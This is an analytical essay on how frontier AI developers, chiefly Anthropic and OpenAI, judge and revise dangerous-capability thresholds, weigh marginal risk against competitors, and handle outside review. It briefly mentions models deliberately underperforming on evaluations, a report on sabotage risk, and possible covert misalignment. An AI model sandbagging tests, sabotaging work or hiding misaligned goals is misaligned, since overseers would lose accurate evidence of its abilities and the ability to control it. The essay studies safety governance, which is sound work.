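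How much doubt should count as a crossing depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous ability than to apply safeguards needlessly. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, and let needless safeguards count as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of *k*. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* with safeguards and *kp* without them, so the developer should treat the model as having crossed whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If the errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cutoff is about 4.8 per cent, and a model with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous needs the safeguards even though it is probably harmless. At *k* = 1,000 the cutoff falls to 0.1 per cent, and the developer would have to treat almost every capable model as having crossed.

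Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may pass a written test without being able to help much in practice, and evaluators can fail to draw out abilities that a model has. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

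When a test is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether a developer treats a threshold as crossed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it. OpenAI's framework contains no general rule of this kind, but it recommends estimating a model's abilities cautiously when the model may be underperforming on purpose.

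### Treating a model as over the line

Both companies have applied safeguards to models without establishing that the models needed them. This is precautionary classification, in which the developer asks whether it can rule the danger out instead of asking, as usual, whether the danger has been shown.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the third of its safety levels. The model's knowledge of weapons had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make them. gentic.news, an AI news site, cites this as a case of Anthropic activating protections while still uncertain about the threshold. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated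 insiders.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. The company described this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it also took a precautionary approach to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, without claiming to have shown that the model could automate a whole attack.

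These decisions disrupted the developers' plans relatively little, because they could apply safeguards and still release the models. Precaution is more disruptive when the required safeguards don't exist. Under version 2.2, Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4, which the company had not yet fully specified. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that need, it could not have released the model until it had defined and built the safeguards. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty at its Critical level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

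A developer can also take a precaution tied to a threshold without finding that a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then a threshold in its policy. It admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The report covered much of what Anthropic would have had to explain if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing it reduced the harm that a mistaken finding could do but did not make the finding less subjective.

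### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. The earlier definition is in *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks). The newer definition is in version 3.4 of the policy.

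| | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and use them | Substitutes for scarce expertise, so that the team can complete the whole process from design to use |
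| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None named | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, in which the team would need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

Anthropic said the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision broadened the definition by lowering the scale of harm, which brought in more weapons. It also narrowed the definition by requiring that a model be able to replace a leading specialist, not just significantly help a team. This excluded models that speed up a team's work but leave it dependent on such a specialist.

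On 9 June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with safeguards that it released to the public. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

A critic could point out that those words resemble the old definition. Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a more demanding test, then reported that its next major model gave significant help but did not meet the new test. Developing and testing a model takes much longer than two weeks, so when Anthropic approved the revision, its staff probably had some idea of what Mythos 5 could do and therefore knew roughly which models the new wording would exclude.

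On a more charitable reading, the old wording was a poor test of the danger. A team with expert support can get significant help from many ordinary research tools. If a shortage of leading specialists prevents such teams from making novel weapons, a test should measure whether a model removes that shortage. Anthropic also disclosed the uplift itself, and gentic.news reports that the company applied protective measures for both thresholds although it had found only CB-1 to be met. In his reply, Amodei said that Anthropic maintains strict biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which compare people who use a model with people who do not.

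A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and would mainly have added to what the company had to explain. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, research on the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advice to policymakers. It would also have had to discuss in a Risk Report whether it met its own recommendations for the industry, which at CB-2 probably include security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

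It is unclear from the published wording whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. The old threshold required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic's statement about uplift gives no scale of harm. The model may have fallen short of both the old and new definitions. Assessing it under both would show whether the revision changed the result.

The burden of proof may have mattered as much as the definition. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy, which originally included a commitment to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The new policy dropped the rule that a model counts as over a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise. Anthropic now discusses whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a move from yes-or-no findings to assessments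 of overall risk. Under the old rule, a "much less clear" judgement could have been a reason to treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold.

Anthropic was more cautious about the lower threshold, CB-1. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons. It nevertheless treated the model as CB-1, whereas uncertainty about CB-2 did not lead it to assume the ability was present.

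gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias such findings towards "not crossed", because evaluators cannot fully test whether a team could design and release a novel weapon. The argument depends on where the burden lies. If a developer has to demonstrate danger, missing evidence favours release. If it has to demonstrate safety, the same missing evidence favours caution. The site proposes intermediate warning levels, which would let weaker evidence trigger some response before a developer was sure.

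Anthropic gave later models the same classification. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the revised test, "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### Strict rules and uncertain findings

Even a rule that allows no exceptions takes effect only when someone finds that it applies. Suppose a company must halt whenever a panel finds that a model has reached Critical, and the panel recognises six out of every ten models that have, so the company stops six. A second company lets its chief executive waive the halt, which he does a quarter of the time, but its panel recognises nine out of ten. The second company stops 6.75 dangerous models in ten on average, more than the first, although its rule looks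 weaker.

Stricter consequences for crossing a threshold can make developers less reliable at judging whether it was crossed. Staff have little reason to resist a finding that only requires them to write another report. But if the finding would halt a project worth billions of dollars, anyone who wants the project to continue has a reason to question the tests, ask for more of them, or argue that the model broke into too few systems to count as "many". A company can still make an inconvenient finding, as OpenAI did when it designated Astra.

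Tests specified in advance would reduce this pressure, but Anthropic's October 2024 policy replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change gave evaluators more freedom but still required them to make the case that a model was safe. Since February 2026 they have kept that freedom, but the requirement no longer applies.

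### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's abilities only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions on the evidence but does not have to. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI followed its procedure without being able to repeat the central judgement.

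Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 does not trigger this requirement. The reviewers receive a version with almost no redactions and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review of any Risk Report.

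There is little outside evidence on CB-2. A group called MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 finding using public information and highlighted how much it depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the group knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from 28 May, more than three months before the model's release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card similarly lists expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated evaluations for CB-1, but only one automated evaluation for CB-2. Trials with human experts may be better evidence than automated tests, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

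*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for which METR had access to the unredacted text. One way to cross the automated research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed. In July, Anthropic had clarified that it would not count acceleration from AI that only offset a slowdown from other causes. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", but METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated it.

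Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year. Speeding this up by a factor of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76-fold, and a factor of 2 would give 81-fold. An error of a few per cent in the estimate could change the finding. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Zvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

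On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion covers only one model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic's policy makes outside review depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a finding about future models makes the review compulsory.

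Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for measured acceleration, which would mean acting after it had begun, but a forecast is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects, and that forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not publish. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

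Amodei has since called for checks that would not depend on a company's consent. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they found the risks unacceptable. They would still have to decide what counts as "unacceptable", but the company would no longer decide alone.

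## Exceptions for less careful competitors, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Judging a model's risk also requires deciding what to compare it with. If other companies already sell similar models with weaker safeguards, a model can carry a large total risk but add very little to the risk that already exists. OpenAI's policy has an exception for this situation. Anthropic's policy used to have one in a footnote, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 because of the same problem.

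### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the chance of a catastrophe with the model minus the chance under some baseline. If releasing a hypothetical model would bring the chance of a catastrophic attack in the coming year to 11 in 100,000, how much of that risk the model adds would depend on the baseline.

| Baseline | Chance under the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
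| The models now on the market | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The coming year as the company expects it to go if it withholds the model | 10.8 in 100,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |

The forecast gives the highest baseline because the company expects a rival to release a similar model within a few months. The marginal risk is 45 times as large when measured from the tools of 2021 instead. Evaluators can find out what people could do in 2021 and can test the models now on the market, but the forecast is a guess about other companies' plans.

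Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A dangerous model whose weights people have already downloaded poses unavoidable risks because nobody can recall it, but a law or an agreement between companies might still prevent a rival's next model.

### OpenAI's clause 4.3

Clause 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, version 2, applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has done this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

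- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A competitor's carelessness about biology therefore gives OpenAI no reason to relax its cybersecurity safeguards. Within one area, though, the clause does not distinguish between High and Critical models, so OpenAI could in principle require weaker safeguards for a Critical model because a competitor has a High model without safeguards. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, since a Critical model by definition creates a new route to severe harm that the competitor's model does not.

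Staying more protective than the competitor is not hard if the competitor does almost nothing. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the competitor's stop 20. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30 and still be the more protective company. Whether that would add to the overall risk depends on the models. If the two are equally useful to attackers, the change adds little, because anyone OpenAI stops can already go to the competitor. If OpenAI's model is better, attackers will switch to it, which adds to the risk. The trigger requires only that the competitor's system be High or Critical, not that it match OpenAI's, so the main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

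OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using clause 4.3, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from competitors' models whenever it judges safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement. The group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because rivals had released similar models, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment. The standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is hard to tell a more lenient reading of that phrase from a lower standard, even if clause 4.3 covers only changes to the standard and not how the group applies it.

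Anthropic's exception was in footnote 17 of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic wrote that if another developer went ahead without equivalent protection, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might then lower its required safeguards.

| | OpenAI, clause 4.3 | Anthropic, footnote 17 |
|---|---|---|
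| What the competitor does | Develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| Proof | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it | None specified |
| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None specified |
| Minimum safeguards | More protective than the competitor's | None specified |
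| Disclosure | Acknowledge the adjustment and share supporting information | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's |
| Other duties | None | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |

OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's on almost every point. Anthropic could lower its safeguards based on a forecast that a competitor would build the system, while OpenAI must wait until the competitor has built it. But only Anthropic promised to seek a remedy for any danger that led it to lower its safeguards.

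Meta has less need of an exception, because a competitor's release can take a model below its relative thresholds without anyone invoking a clause.

### Why nobody's model seems to matter

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. The chance of a catastrophic attack in a year is 1 in 10,000 if none of the models is available and 5 in 10,000 if at least one is, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing only its own model would not lower the risk, even though withdrawing all three would lower it by four-fifths.

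More formally, let R(S) be the risk when the set of models S is available. The marginal risk of model *i* is R(S) minus R(S without *i*). In the example, each of the three models has a marginal risk of zero, but together they add a risk of 4 in 10,000. No company's calculation includes that added risk, and a regulator that approved every model with a low marginal risk would approve all three.

The same reasoning can weaken safeguards over time. If every careful company had an exception like OpenAI's, but without the condition on overall risk, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Each step would look small compared with what was already on the market. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the other developer to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but that condition only prevents OpenAI's safeguards from being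 the weakest.

Anthropic argues the opposite in the introduction to the third version of its policy. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, Anthropic says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. In the example, a company that withdraws alone leaves the risk at 5 in 10,000 and gives up its revenue and much of its influence.

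This argument is strongest when rivals already have an equally dangerous model. If they are three months behind, a company that holds back delays the danger by three months, which avoids about a quarter of the year's added risk, or 1 in 10,000 in the example. That reduction matters, but whether it justifies holding back depends on what the company would have done with its lead, and on whether its restraint makes rivals hurry or lets them be careful as well.

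The two arguments are compatible. In the example, no company can reduce the risk alone, but the three together can reduce it a great deal. The natural promise is therefore conditional, with each company agreeing to hold back if the others do. But if all three wait for evidence that the others are being careful, they can keep their promises forever without any of them becoming careful.

### What version 2.2 required

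Before the rewrite, Anthropic's promise applied to its own models whatever their benefits. Anthropic weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it set the standards in version 2.2, and it believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment. Once a model had crossed a threshold, the policy had no further step for weighing its benefits against missing safeguards.

Under Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking certain answers and keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.

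If a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable until that security was in place, and it would pause any training run that reached the same level of capability. Training could continue before safeguards against misuse were ready. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these measures only rarely.

The text was less complete at higher levels. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights, and it expected that even this might not be enough. It had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved, but it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. Under that promise, it would have to delay such a model until it had defined the standard.

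### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the rule against training or deploying a model without the required safeguards. Anthropic said the old policy had committed it to reducing its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whether or not other developers did the same. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to doing alone.

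Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it promises certain protections but does not predict whether they will meet the recommended standard. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in risk-reducing practices, which is a comparison with competitors rather than a level of safety.

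In its announcement, Anthropic said that parts of the old policy had worked. It had developed better classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this did not happen. Its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where nobody could tell whether they had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such a study ends.

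This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will produce agreement among companies and governments. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop a limit on its own models, because under version 2.2 it was already supposed to apply the safeguards in doubtful cases.

Anthropic also argued that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest of five security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic now recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level for novel weapons and automated research. Version 2.2 likewise described ASL-4 as protection against theft by state-level attackers and did not mention the fifth level, although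 it left room for a stricter standard for automated research.

Even so, Anthropic may have been right that it could not meet ASL-4 alone. It considered defining the higher standards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Openly weakening the promise at least lets outsiders see what the company gave up, which they could not have seen if it had kept the strict wording and filled in the missing definitions loosely.

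Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the rule on required safeguards with company plans, industry recommendations, Risk Reports, and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research; stated that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not cover |
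| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again; allowed a Risk Report to describe the position up to 30 days before publication; required Anthropic to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

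Anthropic added the sentence about pausing after readers questioned version 3.0. It said that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. The new text goes slightly further, since Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. The addition creates no duty to pause, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide against it.

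### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist but did not greatly speed up research would cross the threshold for novel weapons, but Appendix A would not apply to it. If Anthropic has built a highly capable model or soon will, its obligations depend on its competitors.

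| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
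| At least one of them is close and careless | No promise to delay |
| It cannot tell | To use its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises that if a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Appendix A reverses the default in footnote 17. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a careless competitor came along. Now it has to delay only if it can establish that there is no such competitor. If it is unsure, it is free to decide for itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such a competitor exists.

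Anthropic's promise to match its competitors does not apply if even one of them is careless. Suppose four rivals are close to building a highly capable model, and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence that each one is careful. The chance of obtaining it for all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight rivals, it is about 17 per cent. The commitment therefore becomes less likely to apply as the industry grows, even if the typical developer is no less careful than before.

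The promise that applies when Anthropic leads has a different limit, because delay shrinks the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs ten months to show that the risk is contained, it must wait only until its lead is no longer significant. The appendix then allows it to proceed without the argument. The lead therefore limits how long the promise can require Anthropic to wait, and that may not be long. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

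There is a case for this design, because the promise applies when restraint works, according to Anthropic's own theory. While Anthropic is well ahead, a pause does the world little harm because no rival is about to release something worse, and one company's restraint does the most to lower total risk. Once a careless rival has caught up, further delay may achieve nothing. But Anthropic decides how large its lead is, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the lead has gone.

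Zinner reports that in November Anthropic declared the threshold for automated research met on the basis of future models, which made Appendix A relevant in practice. If those models are imminent, Anthropic meets the appendix's condition on its own progress. It would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor who will is careful. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one would be hard to get, because rivals are a few months behind.

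At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a proactive step towards a higher standard. Appendix A requires such a step in very few circumstances, although it always permits one.

The appendix depends on the definition of "highly capable", so each revision of the research threshold also changes when Anthropic might have to delay. Version 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended pace it has observed, in each case without significant help from AI. That is probably harder to reach, since the fastest observed pace is normally above the average. Anthropic described the first of these revisions as mostly a clarification and said that the threshold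 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### How Risk Reports weigh benefits

Anthropic now weighs risks against benefits in each Risk Report instead of applying the old limit. It prescribes no unit for measuring either, no formula for comparing them, and no margin by which the benefits must exceed the risks.

Anthropic's policy page says the new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In the August 2026 report, however, Anthropic stated the main claims of its argument about misaligned AI in words rather than numbers. It considered it "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It rated the expected harm from misalignment it already knows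 about as "low".

Readers of the same claims can take such words to mean quite different things. One reader might put "very unlikely" at 1 per cent and think the safeguards have a 70 per cent chance of working, which makes the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain 0.3 per cent. Another might choose 5 per cent and 55 per cent, which gives about 2.3 per cent, more than seven times as much. Giving numbers would expose the disagreement, but Anthropic might not have good grounds for choosing any, as the earlier discussion of false precision suggests.

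Describing risks and benefits in words also makes it hard to check how a company weighed them. In the invented example of the medical model, the cost-benefit rule could rank the options because risks and benefits were both counted in lives. When a company instead describes the risk as low and the benefits as large, the conclusion follows almost automatically, and readers can't tell how much larger the risk would have to be to change it. A verbal comparison gives the least guidance when a model's risk is not low, which is when the weighing matters most.

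Anthropic has separate rules for decisions that rely on its competitors' behaviour. They apply if it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution is small. Anthropic must then describe in its report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, and any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier. If the argument about marginal contribution plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

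Those benefits may include Anthropic's own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Counting this is reasonable, since a company without frontier models would have less to study and might have less influence. But it favours almost any model that keeps Anthropic at the frontier, however risky, and an outsider would find it very hard to measure. Counting it also makes the company's commercial success part of the argument that its models are good for the world.

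Anthropic may publish this weighing of benefits against risks after the decision, because Risk Reports appear only every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but does not have to weigh the benefits again. A model released a week after one report could be in use for almost six months before Anthropic explained publicly why its benefits justified its risks. Under version 2.2, the company had to share its decision and the supporting report with the board and the Trust before going ahead. It now tells them promptly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a Risk Report, except where marginal risk is a major factor.

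Some duties under the new policy are firm. Anthropic must keep its protections against the misuse of its models for known weapons at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must maintain it or disclose any noteworthy change. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures. The review covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had explained why the benefits outweighed the risks without considering whether they did.

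### Was the old promise ever a commitment?

The idea behind the rewrite dates back to at least 2024, when Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, allowed for both escape clauses and early revision in his Carnegie Endowment essay on if-then commitments. On this view, a company that revises its promises as it learns and refuses to be the only one bound by them is using if-then commitments as intended.

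Critics think Anthropic abandoned a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Zvi reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who charges that the third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. The list also includes a remark Calvin attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". That remark sums up the premise of the rewrite, and it would justify keeping up with almost any rival.

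The charge is slightly too broad, because Anthropic still promises to delay on its own when it has a clear lead. But the charge is right about the case that matters most to critics, in which Anthropic cannot show that a model is safe and a careless competitor is close behind. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop in that case unless it invoked the footnote, but the policy has not required this since February 2026.

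Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, including its strict biological filters, its delay of the Mythos model, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that the disadvantages were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes restrain itself voluntarily. It doesn't replace a promise, which is meant to let others predict what the company will do when restraint harms it more than it has so far.

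The text of version 2.2 weakens both sides' arguments. Anyone who thought the old promise was unconditional had overlooked footnote 17 and the board's power to change the policy. The exception was easy to miss because Anthropic's own summary stated the commitment without it, and it appeared only in that footnote, on the policy's thirteenth page.

But the footnote also weakens Anthropic's explanation. The company said that its old policy ignored what other developers did, but the footnote reserved the right to lower its safeguards if one of them raced ahead. To use that right, Anthropic would have had to identify such a developer, or at least one that was about to pass a threshold. It conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This means it gave up the general rule before any developer had met the condition for the exception. The new policy is stricter, however,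 about how Anthropic can rely on competitors' behaviour. It requires a detailed public justification and the approval of two bodies, while the footnote required very little of Anthropic once it applied.

The old policy changed what Anthropic spent money on, so the claim that the promise was never a commitment goes too far in that respect. Anthropic credits the policy with making it treat safeguards as requirements for launching models, and it still uses the classifiers it built to comply. However, Anthropic does not list any model that the policy stopped among the policy's successes. Anthropic kept the promise at ASL-3, the only level where it had to, because it could afford to meet that standard.

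The threshold for automated research would have been the harder test. Version 2.2 set it at two years of average progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Anthropic estimated that average at a 35-fold gain a year, so the threshold was a gain of roughly 1,000-fold. The current definition measures progress differently, so the finding of November 2026 suggests but does not prove that Anthropic's future models would also have crossed the old threshold. If they had, Anthropic would have needed two things to train or deploy them: security able to keep state-level attackers from its weights, and a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. It could have met those requirements, waited until it could, or invoked footnote 17 and cited the danger from its competitors. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue its security research, keep its logs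 and publish its reports, but allows it to train the models in the meantime.

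## Who can change or enforce a threshold

Anthropic was able to remove its rule against training models without the required safeguards because it had written the rule itself. A company that finds one of its own thresholds inconvenient can keep it, break it or rewrite it, so the threshold holds only if rewriting it would cost the company more than keeping it. Suppose keeping a threshold would cost a company $500 million in delayed sales, breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost customers and staff, and rewriting it would cost $100 million in bad publicity. The company will rewrite it, and would still do so if a law raised the cost of breaking it to $3 billion.

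### How three companies amend their frameworks

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which is handled in the same way as a recommendation to release a model. So the same people decide where to set a threshold and whether a model can be released under it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but does not promise to announce changes in advance.

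Anthropic's procedure involves more people. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. The company was bound by this procedure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the procedure did not protect the policy's central limit. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, but neither lets the Trust veto a change to a threshold.

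Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to its safety policy. It issued eight versions between September 2023 and the end of May 2026, four of them on or after 24 February 2026. For several versions it also published a redline marking every change from the previous text. Outsiders can see what Anthropic changed, but usually only once the change is in force or about to be.

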